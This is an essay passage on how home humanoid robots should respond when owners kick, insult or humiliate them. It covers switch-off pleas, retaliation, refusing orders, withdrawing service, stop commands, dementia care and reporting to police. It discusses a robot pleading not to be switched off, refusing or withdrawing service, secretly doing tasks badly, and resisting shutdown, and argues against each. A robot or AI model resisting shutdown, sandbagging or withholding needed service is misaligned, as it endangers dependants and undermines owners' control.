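Bartneck and Hu's participants shocked a robot even as it begged them to stop, but an experimenter was there to urge them on. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching ...*, studied what people do without such pressure. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with a Nao robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked.

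For half of the participants, the robot objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said that it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left it on (30%), compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection (2%). Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after the plea, compared with 4.7 seconds without it.

The plea therefore had a clear effect, but 70% of people ignored it even though they had nothing to lose by leaving the robot on. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, while others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong.

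Half of the participants had met a robot that joked and talked about itself, and the other half one that stuck to the task. The robot's manner made no significant difference to whether they left it on. But people hesitated longest when the businesslike robot objected, for an average of 14.4 seconds compared with 6.2 for the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues think the sudden emotion conflicted with the impression people had formed. If they are right, a plea may have less effect once an owner has heard it a few times.

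Pleas may also work less well on the people who most need to hear them. Among participants with very negative attitudes towards robots, the objection made no detectable difference to how long they hesitated. An owner who despises his robot may well respond the same way.

Crying out has had stronger effects in experiments by Marieke Wieringa, who also worked on the study about the robot George. According to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, she let people choose between a boring task and shaking a robot. Most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but they chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds. This is some of the best evidence that a display of distress can prevent mistreatment. But the participants had no grievance against the robot and could do the boring task instead. Some of the children in the Osaka mall attacked the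 robot even though they believed it could suffer.

A plea not to be switched off is also a bad idea in a home because people need to be able to stop a 30-kilogram machine immediately, for example when its arm is pressing on a child's hand. If the plea makes three people in ten leave the robot on, and the rest hesitate twice as long as they otherwise would, the robot is less safe. A company that wants its robot to protest should have it protest only when it is hit.

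### Hitting back

A robot could also defend itself by force. No company is known to plan this for a home robot, but people's judgments of it are informative. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) used footage from a special-effects company that had filmed an actor being bullied and then replaced him with a computer-generated humanoid, so viewers could see the same abuse with either a human or a robot as the victim.

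Each of the 127 people in the analysis watched one version. In 14 clips, men insulted, kicked, taunted or shot at the victim. In two more, the victim fought back. Participants rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required").

| Behaviour | Human victim: mean (SD) | Robot victim: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing the victim | 2.40 (0.49) | 2.53 (0.80) |
| The victim fighting back | 3.74 (1.45) | 2.99 (1.33) |

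People found it no more acceptable to abuse the robot than to abuse the man. But when the victim fought back, they judged the robot more harshly, by about half a standard deviation. They rated the robot's self-defence at around "frowned upon" (3 on the scale) and the man's close to "discretionary" (4). Participants also saw the robot's blows as more abusive, although the movements were identical, and this could statistically explain the whole difference.

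Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves. Many people think about animals in roughly the same way. Alternatively, people may expect a robot to be more rational than an angry man, or may think of films in which machines rise up against humans.

The practical case against retaliation would be strong even if people approved of it. A robot has less reason to fight back than a person, who could be killed, because a company can replace its damaged parts. NEO is soft and fairly light, but it could still knock over a child or an elderly person, and stronger robots could do more harm. A robot that lectures people will only irritate them if it mistakes harmless behavior for abuse, but even one such mistake would be unacceptable in a robot that hits people. Milder force is also risky. In the original video, the robot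 first grabs a hockey stick from one of its tormentors and throws it away. In a kitchen, a robot that did the same could end up wrestling an angry man for a broom while his daughter stands next to them.

A robot should not strike, grab or push anyone to protect itself. It can protect its joints by going slack or folding in its arms, as long as it doesn't trap anyone's fingers.

### Whether displayed feelings deceive the owner

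When the Nao told people that it was scared, nobody had grounds to believe this claim about its inner life. A robot that whimpers or uses an angry voice implies a similar claim. The objection to all of these responses is that the robot gets better treatment by misleading its owner. Flattery's principle of keeping signs of feeling to a minimum would rule out most of them.

Many adult owners probably know how robots work and aren't fooled by a display of distress, but the objection still applies because the display can manipulate them without deceiving them. People can feel guilty about shaking a crying robot even if they know that the crying is a recording. Wieringa herself describes the robot as one that can "pretend to experience emotional distress". Young children may also be deceived.

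Nishiwaki and colleagues also argue for such displays by asking why anger should be different from the artificial happiness and other lifelike traits that developers already give robots. A robot that beams when its owner comes home but shows nothing when he kicks it is no more honest than one that reacts to both, because it displays only the feelings that customers like. The comparison is a good reason to be suspicious of cheerful robots, but it doesn't show that a fake cry is honest.

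A robot can signal mistreatment without claiming to have feelings, just as a car's warning light indicates an engine problem without implying that the car is worried. The robot could stop, turn its lights amber and say "I stop when someone hits me", which is true. If its sensors detect damage, it could say "my left arm needs checking". By Choi's account, the robot tortoise Shelly is effective because it suspends interaction, and its apparent fear is not essential.

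That account is plausible, but the experiments haven't tested it. The researchers had told the children that Shelly would get scared, and Cozmo looked sad before it shut down. Both successful pauses came with an emotional display, so a plain pause might work less well. Researchers could test this by keeping Shelly's 14-second pause the same and pairing it with a frightened retreat for some children, a factual sentence for others and no explanation for the rest.

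People will sometimes misread even a plain signal. A humanoid that stops and lowers its head, for example, will look sad to many people. But a designer can choose a neutral posture and have the robot answer truthfully when a child asks whether it hurts. Until someone shows that displays of fear or sadness add a lot to a plain signal, a company has little reason to fake them.

### Living with the person who hits it

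A household robot has to keep working for an owner who has kicked it, and that owner may use its reactions in ways the designer didn't intend.

If the robot shuts down whenever someone hits it, an owner who is tired of its voice could silence it with a slap, and so could a child who doesn't want to hear that it is bedtime. Shutting down would then reward the behavior it was supposed to discourage. The easiest way to prevent this is to make asking politely work faster than hitting, for example by having the robot go silent as soon as someone says "be quiet, please."

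A collapse could also please an owner who feels powerful when punishing a robot, as two participants in Rossmy and colleagues' study did. This is another reason to prefer a neutral posture to a bowed head.

Stopping safely is also harder for a humanoid than for a tortoise. A robot that cuts its power in the middle of a step can fall on someone, and one that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil is more dangerous than one that carries on. The robot should put down whatever it is holding, turn off the hob if it was cooking, and step back from people before it stands still or sits. If someone in the house relies on the robot, it should still answer calls for help during the pause. The pause should last for seconds; suspending housework for hours is a much more serious step.

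After the pause, the robot should go back to work without sulking. If its anger counter carried over from one evening to the next, the robot would punish the owner for something he may already regret and be short-tempered with everyone else in the house.

During setup, the household could choose a place for the robot to retreat to, away from the children's bedrooms and where it won't block anyone's way to the front door. The robot should move there only if the path is clear, at a normal pace and without turning its back on a staircase. If the owner follows it, it should sit down where it is so that it doesn't lead an angry person through the rest of the house.

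## Refusing orders and withdrawing service

An owner loses much less when his robot refuses one order than when it withdraws its service. He misses only some amusement if the robot won't bark like a dog for his guests, but his family may go without dinner if it stops cooking because he kicked it. A company therefore needs much better reasons to let its robots withdraw service than to let them refuse an order.

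### Orders a robot might refuse

Suppose the man who kicked his robot over a broken plate orders it, in front of friends, to crawl across the carpet, bark and tell everyone how stupid it is. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that robots must be able to reject orders that break moral norms and could harm people. This order is a harder case than an order to hit a guest, because it is debatable whether it harms anyone.

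Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, describe five tests that Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed for whether a robot should accept an order:

1. Does the robot know how to do it?
2. Is it physically able to do it?
3. Can it do it now, given its other work?
4. Does its social role oblige it to?
5. Would doing it break a norm?

A capable humanoid ordered to crawl and bark could pass the first three tests. A housekeeper's role doesn't include either act, but the owner partly decides his robot's role and may say he bought it to entertain people. The refusal then depends on the last test, which requires one of the moral arguments against mistreatment. The expressive argument fits best if the insult demeans women or another group.

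An order to crawl can also be innocent. A father pretending to be a dog with his toddler may want the robot to join in. Degrading speech is easier to recognize than a degrading posture, because few games require a robot to repeat a slur about itself. A cautious company could have its robot refuse to repeat the slur but agree to crawl unless the humiliation is obvious.

Slavkovik and colleagues think a machine must explain any refusal, and that people should often be able to overrule it. In their scheme, a user cannot overrule a refusal if the task is impossible or would endanger others. He can overrule one if the order is unethical, antisocial or illegal, provided he understands what is wrong with it and accepts liability. If the task would damage only the machine, he can overrule the refusal in an emergency. They also ask who has the right to damage the machine, which is easier to settle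 when the user has bought it than when he subscribes to it.

Under this scheme, the man could still make the robot crawl by accepting responsibility. An override is useful when the robot has misunderstood, for example because the family is rehearsing a play. But if the robot objects in front of the guests and then obeys, the humiliation is worse than if it had never objected. The company could let the owner correct a misunderstanding by saying "It's for a play," but not override the robot by saying "because I said so." He could lie about the play, but that would do little harm.

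Slavkovik and colleagues want an override for cases such as a robot taxi that refuses an illegal U-turn while its passenger is trying to reach a hospital. Ordering a robot to call itself stupid has no such urgency, so it doesn't need an override. Shouting shouldn't work as an override either, since owners may already learn that anger gets better answers from a model.

The robot should also refuse openly. Anthropic trains its Claude chatbots on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character the company wants them to have. The document says that Claude can act as a conscientious objector but should not secretly withhold effort on a task. A household robot that agreed to wash up and then deliberately did it badly would break the same rule, and its owner couldn't tell the protest from a fault.

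### How firmly to refuse

In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Ryan Blake Jackson, Ruchen Wen and Tom Williams tested whether the wording of a refusal should match the seriousness of the order. Fifty-eight Americans watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left to take a phone call, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there was money in the absent student's wallet.

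The robot refused either by asking whether the student was sure about making such a request or by rebuking the student and saying that the request was wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations and rated the robot's harshness from 0 to 100, with 50 as ideal.

| Request | Refusal as a question | Refusal as a rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint about the game | About right | Much too harsh, and people liked the robot less |
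| A look in the wallet | Perhaps too soft, with no clear loss of liking | About right, with no clear loss of liking |

Jackson and colleagues found much stronger evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint than that the question was too soft for the wallet. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was almost 89,000 for the first finding and only 2.7, which is weak evidence, for the second. They conclude that a robot should err on the side of a milder refusal.

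An order to crawl is probably closer to the hint than to the wallet, since it invades nobody's privacy. Participants also saw the student and the robot as near equals, so an owner may find a rebuke from his own appliance harsher than they did. And because they were judging how a robot treated someone else, the experiment doesn't show how owners react when their own robot refuses them at home.

Rebuking an owner is riskier in front of guests. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) applies politeness theory, which holds that people want others' approval and want to be free from control. A rebuke threatens both, because it makes the offender look bad in front of others and seems to tell him what to do. If his friends are laughing at him, he may try to win the exchange.

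The robot can make this less likely by offering an alternative. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse orders, distinguishes empathic refusals, in which the robot expresses worry, from constructive ones, in which it proposes an alternative. For example, if a supervisor asks for an overloaded crate, the constructive robot offers to fetch a dolly. At the party, the robot could say, "I don't do that one, but I can bring the drinks." The reply doesn't claim hurt feelings, and it resembles the changes of subject that halved repeat offences in Li and colleagues' chatbot experiment.

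Even a mild refusal has to make clear that the robot won't obey. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) warns that a badly worded question can suggest that a robot is willing to follow an order it would reject, and can weaken people's own moral norms. If the man tells the robot to insult itself and it asks which insult he would like, it has in effect agreed. Neither refusal in Jackson and colleagues' experiment implied any willingness, and neither changed how acceptable people thought it would be for the robot to obey. A clear refusal may therefore avoid doing harm without improving anyone's moral norms.

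### Sparrow's dilemma about sexual demands

Refusal can create a problem of its own when the demand is sexual. In a 2017 paper, Robert Sparrow described a dilemma about realistic female robots. If such a robot can refuse sex, a user can ignore the refusal, and his act then represents the rape of a woman. Some users would probably try this even if the manufacturer never intended it. If the robot cannot refuse, it represents a woman who always consents. Sparrow also considers a harsher reading, in which sex with a robot that cannot refuse always represents rape because nobody has consented.

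He objects to simulated rape because he thinks it may lead to more real rape, expresses disrespect for women, and reveals a serious defect of character.

Anco Peeters and Pim Haselager defend robots that can refuse, and suggest that a sex robot with a "consent module" could help some people practise compassion in supervised therapy. That may be right, but someone using the robot at home has no therapist supervising them and can ignore the module.

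Someone could also reply that adults act out such scenes with willing partners, and that using a robot harms even fewer people. But a willing partner can end the scene, and her real consent makes it a game, whereas a robot has no consent to give outside the performance. A better reply is to change what the robot represents, because a device that doesn't resemble a woman would imply little about whether women consent. Many buyers of sex robots presumably want the resemblance, though.

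The dilemma is easier to manage for a robot sold to do housework. The robot can say "I don't have that function" and step back, which describes a product's limits without acting out a woman saying no. It should not plead, struggle or cry, because that would create the scene that Sparrow objects to. The company cannot stop a man from using the motionless machine and imagining whatever he likes, but it doesn't have to program the robot to act out what he imagines.

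### Chatbots that can end a conversation

The main deployed example of withdrawal is a chatbot feature. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its models end conversations in its consumer apps. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says the models should end a conversation only as a last resort, when several attempts at redirection have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user asks them to. They should not do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

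The user can't send any more messages in that conversation, but he can start a new one immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The feature therefore lets the model leave the conversation without punishing the user much.

That fits Anthropic's main reason for the feature, the possible welfare of its models. The company said it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status, and presented the feature as an easy precaution. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 had avoided harmful tasks, shown apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations. Anthropic's examples of these requests involve terrorism and the sexual abuse of children, so the tests are weak evidence that a model would show a similar aversion to being called an idiot for breaking a plate.

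The announcement gives no figures on whether users behaved better afterwards, but a welfare measure can be justified without them. The threshold for ending a conversation also seems high. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter describes trying to get the model to end a chat, but it kept responding.

The constitution of January 2026 adds little detail about abuse. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should be able to set boundaries in interactions it finds distressing. They say Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations with abusive users partly for Claude's wellbeing.

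Anthropic's more specific instructions have changed several times. Willison (2025), a programmer who tracks the instructions Anthropic publishes for its models, quotes a version from November 2025 under which Claude didn't have to apologize to rude users and could "insist on kindness and dignity". For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic added that the model could give someone who mistreated it a single warning and then end the conversation.

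Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that that passage was gone from the published instructions for Fable 5.1. But when he asked the model, it answered that it still had the ability and that the rules were in a part of its instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, so this answer is reasonable but not conclusive evidence. In the 9 November version of *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic asks that model to stay on the problem and not become more submissive when someone abuses it. The passage doesn't mention ending the conversation.

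The published instructions are therefore unclear about which current models can end a conversation. That may be tolerable for a chatbot that almost never does this. A company that sells a robot with a similar ability should publish the rules, because owners can't avoid a withdrawal of service if they don't know what triggers it.

Anthropic has since gone further. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company's usage policy has prohibited sustained and needless abuse of Claude since 12 November 2026. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026), ordinary frustration, criticism and adversarial testing remain acceptable, but repeated cruelty could lead to account restrictions. Home robots need the same distinction between frustration and cruelty. The penalty would be far harsher for their owners,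 since restricting the account of someone who bought a NEO could disable the whole machine.

Microsoft did this before Anthropic. In 2023, after its Bing chatbot had behaved erratically in long exchanges, the chatbot began to end some conversations by saying that it preferred not to continue. No maker of home humanoids is known to have announced a comparable feature.

### When ending a conversation provokes people

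Withdrawal may also make people more abusive. The designers of a cathedral robot had agreed with the church's representatives that it would end a conversation if people repeatedly ignored its questions about the building. One visitor called the robot "a whore", but only after it had ended the conversation. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* calls the reaction particularly unexpected in a place where people usually show respect.

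This is a single incident from one researcher's three days of field notes, so it cannot show how often withdrawal backfires. The group may have turned to insults anyway. But it shows how a false alarm could cause harm at home. If the robot withdraws from an owner who was only joking, it gives him a new reason to be angry and may cause the abuse that withdrawing was meant to avoid.

### Why a robot cannot simply hang up

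Unlike a chatbot ending a conversation, a robot that stops in the middle of a task can cause an accident. It has to put down any hot pan before withdrawing service, as it does before a short pause, and a care robot that is halfway through lifting someone out of bed usually has to finish the lift.

When a chatbot ends a conversation, the user can open another within seconds, but most households will have only one robot. If the robot stops working because a father kicked it, his daughter loses its help too, although she did nothing wrong.

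A half-hour suspension also costs the owner about 34 cents, since a NEO subscription works out at about 68 cents an hour. He would object despite the small sum, because he is paying for a housekeeper that now works only under certain conditions. Whatever the contract allows, his complaint is fair if the company never told him about those conditions. Askell and colleagues recognize the same problem in chatbots, writing that being unhelpful is never automatically the safe choice.

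For a robot, the closest equivalent to ending a chat is to stop conversing but keep working. This also fits the precautionary argument, which applies more to the AI that processes conversation than to the robot's body. A simpler program could listen for "stop", "help" and basic orders, so that the conversational model doesn't have to process the owner's shouting.

### The stop command

The robot must always obey an order to stop, whatever else it refuses, for the same safety reason that it must not plead to be left on. Its power switch must also work, and the robot must never block anyone from reaching the switch.

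Angry people often combine a stop command with abuse. If someone shouts "Stop, you stupid piece of junk!", the robot should stop first, without asking for politer wording or an apology, and respond to the insult later, if at all. The command should work for anyone in the house, including a child whose fingers are in the way, even if only adults can start the robot again.

Safety standards for machinery distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop, in which the machine comes to rest before its power is cut. A robot that is supporting someone's weight needs a controlled stop, since going limp would drop them.

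Anthropic draws a similar line for Claude. Askell and colleagues accept that the model may decline to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but they don't want it to use illegitimate means to resist when an appropriate person tries to stop or pause it, because, they argue, people cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and judgment are good enough to trust. This reason applies at least as strongly to a household robot. An owner can abuse the stop command too, for instance by freezing the robot in a ridiculous pose to amuse his friends, but accepting that abuse is better than letting the robot resist being stopped.

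### Dementia and dependence

Some people who hit or swear at a robot will have dementia. Carers often call such outbursts responsive behaviour, because the person is usually responding to something, such as pain, noise, an infection or a stranger trying to undress them. NICE, which advises the health service in England, tells staff in its 2018 dementia guideline to look for causes such as pain, delirium and unsuitable care before treating someone's distress. Alzheimer's charities commonly advise families to stay calm, avoid arguing, give the person space and try again later.

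A humanoid that walks into a dark bedroom could itself cause a person to lash out. Rebuking her would do little good, because she may not understand the rebuke or may have forgotten it by the next morning. Withdrawing service as a penalty fails for the same reason, and it could leave her without food or medicine. The robot should still step back to give her room, as a human carer would. It can then approach more slowly, or leave the task to a person she knows.

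Paro, a robotic seal for people with dementia, has a suitable response to rough treatment. Its makers programmed it to avoid repeating whatever it was doing just before someone hit it, so the blow serves as information about what the person dislikes.

Researchers studying robots in dementia care have mostly looked at whether the robots calm people. In an Australian trial published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues studied 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. Some spent time with Paro, a robotic seal, some with a Paro whose robotic features were switched off, and the rest received usual care. Video recordings showed less agitation with the working Paro than with usual care, but a standard questionnaire showed no difference between the groups.

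The trial wasn't designed to study how often residents attacked the robot or how it should respond, and there seems to be little research on either question. A humanoid that helps someone wash is also much more intrusive than a robotic seal on their lap. A company that wants to sell robots for dementia care should therefore test the robots' responses to attacks with professional carers present before relying on those responses in a home.

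An owner's dependence on the robot also matters when he knows what he is doing. A man with Parkinson's disease who insults his robot all day still needs his tablets on time, because he may be unable to move properly if they are late. The robot can decline to joke with him or to call itself names, but it should not make food, medicine, help getting to the toilet or a phone call conditional on his manners.

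A human carer can leave a client who abuses her, though her employer should arrange a replacement. Her case for leaving is much stronger than a robot's, because she has a body that can be hurt and a life outside the job. At night, there may also be no one to replace the robot. Anthropic lets some Claude models end abusive conversations, but not when someone may be at imminent risk of harm. That exception, like the employer's duty to arrange a replacement, protects people who need help. A household robot needs a broader exception, because a missed meal or tablet can do harm hours later.

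The robot cannot reliably work out who depends on it and for what, so the household should list the essential services when it sets the robot up. If it is unclear whether a service is essential, the robot should treat it as essential.

### One evening under a graded policy

The policy below is an untested illustration, and its times are guesses that a company would need to adjust. It assumes that the man lives with his six-year-old daughter and his elderly mother, who takes tablets at eight o'clock. It also assumes that the robot can reliably bring her the tablets, which few robots on sale in 2026 could do.

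| What the man does | What the robot suspends | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| 6.10 pm: insults it over a broken plate | Nothing | Everything |
| 6.20 pm: insults it for the third time in ten remarks | Small talk and jokes with him for 10 minutes | Housework, his practical requests and conversation with the others |
| 6.40 pm: kicks it | All movement for 15 seconds, then work within his reach for 30 minutes | Housework elsewhere, essential services and safety alerts |
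| 8.00 pm: kicks it as it carries the tablets | Nothing, apart from a moment to steady itself | The delivery |

After the first insult, the robot admits that it broke the plate and offers to sweep up. It doesn't comment on the owner's language, because he has a real complaint and may not insult it again.

When the insults continue, the robot gives one warning. After the next insult, it says, "I'm going to stop chatting for ten minutes. I'll carry on with the dishes." The owner knows what has changed and for how long. His daughter can still ask for help with her reading, and she has heard a calm way to set a limit that she could use herself.

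Requiring three insults within ten remarks protects the family from false alarms. Suppose, as before, that they make 300 remarks a day and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If a single flag were enough, the robot would stop chatting about three times a day for no reason. If mistakes were independent, the chance that at least two of the nine remarks before a flagged one were also flagged would be about 0.34%, which reduces the unjustified pauses to about one every three months. The true rate would be higher because mistakes come in clusters. A couple who like to trade insults could set off the detector several times in a minute, so they need a setting that turns this step off.

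When its owner kicks it, the robot puts down what it is holding, steps back and stands still for about as long as the shutdown that Tan and colleagues tested. It says, "I stop when someone kicks me," and checks its joints. If they work, it goes to fold laundry in another room. If one is damaged, it avoids stairs and hot pans until someone has inspected the joint. It would take the same safety precaution after a fall.

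A robot should not suspend all housework when the man who owns it abuses it. Doing so would punish the whole family and give him another grievance, and there is no evidence that it would make him kinder. Losing his dinner may be the only consequence he would notice, but he could also take it out on whoever has to cook instead.

At eight o'clock, the robot is carrying a glass of water and the tablets to his mother when he kicks it again. It steadies the tray, moves out of reach and continues once the way is clear. If he blocks the stairs, it doesn't push past, but tells him the tablets are due and asks him to take them up. If he won't, it phones the relative the family chose for such cases. The 30-minute limit on working near him starts again only after his mother has her tablets.

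The robot resumes full service automatically when the time is up, without requiring an apology. If it did require one, a person who needs its help would have to say sorry whether or not he had done anything wrong, and the robot couldn't tell whether he meant it. The daughter might learn something from hearing her father apologize, but the grandmother is in a better position to ask him to.

The steps for refusing orders and withdrawing service don't apply if the grandmother knocks the tray away because she has dementia and doesn't recognize the robot by her bed. The robot backs off, turns on a lamp and waits a few minutes before offering the tablets again. It never presses her to take them. If she refuses a second time, it fetches her son, even though he kicked the robot.

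## Reporting mistreatment, remote operators and the law

Reporting mistreatment means telling someone who was not there what the owner did. The man who kicks his robot over a broken plate might put up with a robot that steps back, but would probably feel betrayed by one that told his wife, the manufacturer or the police. Mistakes also do more harm when they involve people outside the house. A robot that pauses for no reason can go back to work after 15 seconds, while a family may need months to recover from a mistaken visit by the police.

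### Who could receive a report

| Recipient | What they could do with a report | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, through a private log | Notice a pattern in his own behaviour, or correct a false alarm | He can ignore it |
| Another adult in the home | Talk to him, or keep the children away when he is angry | He may take it out on that person |
| The maker | Repair damage and improve the robot | It also decides warranty claims |
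| A care agency | Look for the cause of an outburst and change the care | The client loses some privacy |
| The police | Protect a person in danger | They can rarely do anything about the robot |

The mildest option is to give the owner a log of how he treats the robot. He might see that he swore at it on nine of the last ten evenings, though nobody has tested whether this would change his behavior. A log can also do harm if one person controls the account. Leonie Tanczer and colleagues at University College London have described how abusers use connected devices to monitor their partners, and a controlling husband could read the robot's log to check on his wife.

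Reports of mistreatment are most useful to care agencies. For example, if a grandmother with dementia hits the robot only when it wakes her, her carers can change when it visits.

Some makers already receive relevant data. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* explains that Spot, a four-legged robot, sends the company a record of falls and collisions whenever the robot is online. Customers can turn this off on the Enterprise version but not the Explorer version. The record helps with repairs, but a count of falls doesn't show whether someone kicked the robot or it tripped on a rug.

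### When the police have a reason to act

In most legal systems, people who break their own property generally commit no offence. In England and Wales, for example, the Criminal Damage Act 1971 covers damage to someone else's property. Damaging one's own property is an offence under the act if the person intends to endanger someone's life or is reckless about doing so.

The police therefore have nothing to investigate when a man kicks or insults a NEO he has bought. This may be different if he rents the robot or owns it jointly with his wife.

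The situation also changes if the owner uses the robot to frighten someone. A husband might smash it in front of his wife and tell her that she is next. Prosecutors in England and Wales recognise that destroying household goods can be part of controlling or coercive behaviour, which has been a crime since 2015. In that case his wife is the victim, and the robot's record is evidence of what he did to her.

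The robot should therefore report to the police only when a person is in danger. If it sees the man hit his daughter, that is an emergency whether or not he has ever mistreated the robot.

### Mistreatment as a clue to violence against people

A company might still want its robot to report kicks and insults as a warning sign, on the theory that a man who attacks the robot may also attack his family. The evidence is very weak. Strait and colleagues found that people who had abused a robot on Twitter posted more abuse in general, but their study didn't measure violence. Even the link between cruelty to animals and violence against people, which researchers have studied for decades, is a correlation. Nobody has published data on how often people who mistreat a household robot are violent at home.

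A robot would also be wrong about most of the mistreatment it reported. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 interactions with robots are abusive. A detector catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- True alarms: 9
- False alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200
- Share of alarms that are true: 9 / 209 ≈ 4.3%

About 200 of the 209 alarms are false, even though the detector classifies 98% of interactions correctly. To make even half of the alarms true, the company would have to cut the share of harmless interactions the detector flags from 2% to about 0.09%.

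The alarms would be even less useful for predicting violence. Suppose that 5% of households include a violent adult, and that mistreatment of the robot is twice as common in those households as in others (both numbers are invented). Confirmed mistreatment would raise the chance of a violent adult from 5% to about 9.5%. An unconfirmed alarm would raise it only to about 5.2%, because nearly all alarms come from harmless remarks. Even if mistreatment were ten times as common in violent households, an unconfirmed alarm would raise the chance only to about 6.3%. The police should not visit a family because of such an alarm.

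Human reviewers could filter out most of the false alarms, but they would have to watch or listen to about 200 harmless moments in people's homes to find 9 abusive ones, and most of those 9 would be legal.

### Recordings from inside the home

A robot that records mistreatment also records whatever else is happening in the room. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer who used to work for the New York Attorney General. She says companies like 1X can collect live video of a home and images of the people in it, including children. She also warns that data an owner considers private may be sought by subpoena or search warrant, or obtained by an intruder.

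Police have already sought recordings from smart speakers. In 2015 a man died in a hot tub at the home of James Bates in Bentonville, Arkansas. Police charged Bates with murder and asked Amazon for recordings from his Echo speaker. Amazon objected on free-speech grounds but handed over the recordings in 2017 after Bates agreed. Prosecutors dropped the charge later that year. In 2018 a New Hampshire judge ordered Amazon to hand over Echo recordings in a case over the killing of two women.

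A smart speaker normally sends a recording to the company only after it detects its wake word. A humanoid can follow people from room to room and may need to process more of what they say. Jang and colleagues describe an audio feature that lets NEO recognize when someone is speaking to it. This presumably requires analysing some speech that people meant for each other.

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to disclose personal information to law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is necessary or appropriate to comply with the law or lawful requests. The company may also use information to investigate "unethical" activity, a term broad enough to cover cruelty to a robot. But 1X wrote the policy mainly for website visitors. The policy has no section on video from a robot's cameras and no fixed deadline for deleting data.

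Employees and contractors can misuse recordings too. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission said that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had watched thousands of videos of female customers in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that contract workers had posted images from test versions of a robot vacuum to private online groups, including one of a woman on the toilet.

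If a company wants a record of mistreatment, a line of text such as "Tuesday, 6.40 pm: struck on the left side, no damage" reveals much less than a video. The robot could store the text without sending it to the company, and delete it after a month. Text would be weaker evidence in court, but most entries would describe nothing illegal.

Guests pose a further problem because they haven't agreed to the owner's settings. In California, for example, recording a confidential conversation generally requires the consent of everyone taking part.

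### Duties to report and rules for AI companies

American states require teachers, doctors and many other professionals to report suspected child abuse, and many states have similar rules for people who care for older adults. These duties concern harm to people, so they do not require a carer to report a client for kicking a robot.

A robot has no such duty, because these laws apply to people and organizations. But they could apply to a remote operator who sees a parent beat a child. Texas and New Jersey require anyone who suspects child abuse to report it. The operator's duty is less clear if she works in one state and the robot is in another. California's list of mandatory reporters includes commercial photo processors, who must report certain sexual images of children. Legislators could add operators of home robots to such lists.

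AI companies have also made their own rules for contacting the police. In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers looked at conversations in which ChatGPT users seemed to be planning to harm others. The reviewers could refer a case to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm at that time, citing privacy.

A strict threshold for reporting can miss real danger. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police, because it had seen no imminent threat. It later said it would refer more such cases to the police. This is a reason to take threats against people more seriously, but not to report someone for kicking a robot.

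Claude's constitution, written by Anthropic, asks its AI model Claude to basically rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorization, at least for now. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet and that mistakes could be serious. A household robot that hears half an argument through a door could also misjudge what is happening and do serious harm by reporting it.

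A reasonable default is for the robot to call the emergency services when anyone in the house asks it to, or when someone has collapsed and doesn't respond. The owner should not be able to disable this, because he may be the person the others need protection from. The company should explain the default during setup.

### The person behind the cameras

When an employee is steering the robot, anyone who insults it also insults that employee. Remote operation may be common at first. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO in late October 2026 as already on sale but still controlled by an operator.

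The available accounts of these sessions describe many protections for customers. According to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025), an operator cannot take control without the owner's approval. The owner can stop the operator from sending the robot into certain areas, and 1X can blur the people in the house. NEO's ear rings change colour while an operator is active. Ynetnews' *NEO* adds that owners can limit remote control to certain times of day. Robots in Life's *1X NEO*, a third-party guide, also lists background checks, confidentiality agreements and a filter that masks personal conversations.

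All of these measures protect the household from the operator, and none of the accounts includes any protection for the operator, such as a right to end the session when an owner gropes the robot or makes sexual remarks. The machine-written entry for NEO in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes*, also leaves out workers and lists consumers as the affected group.

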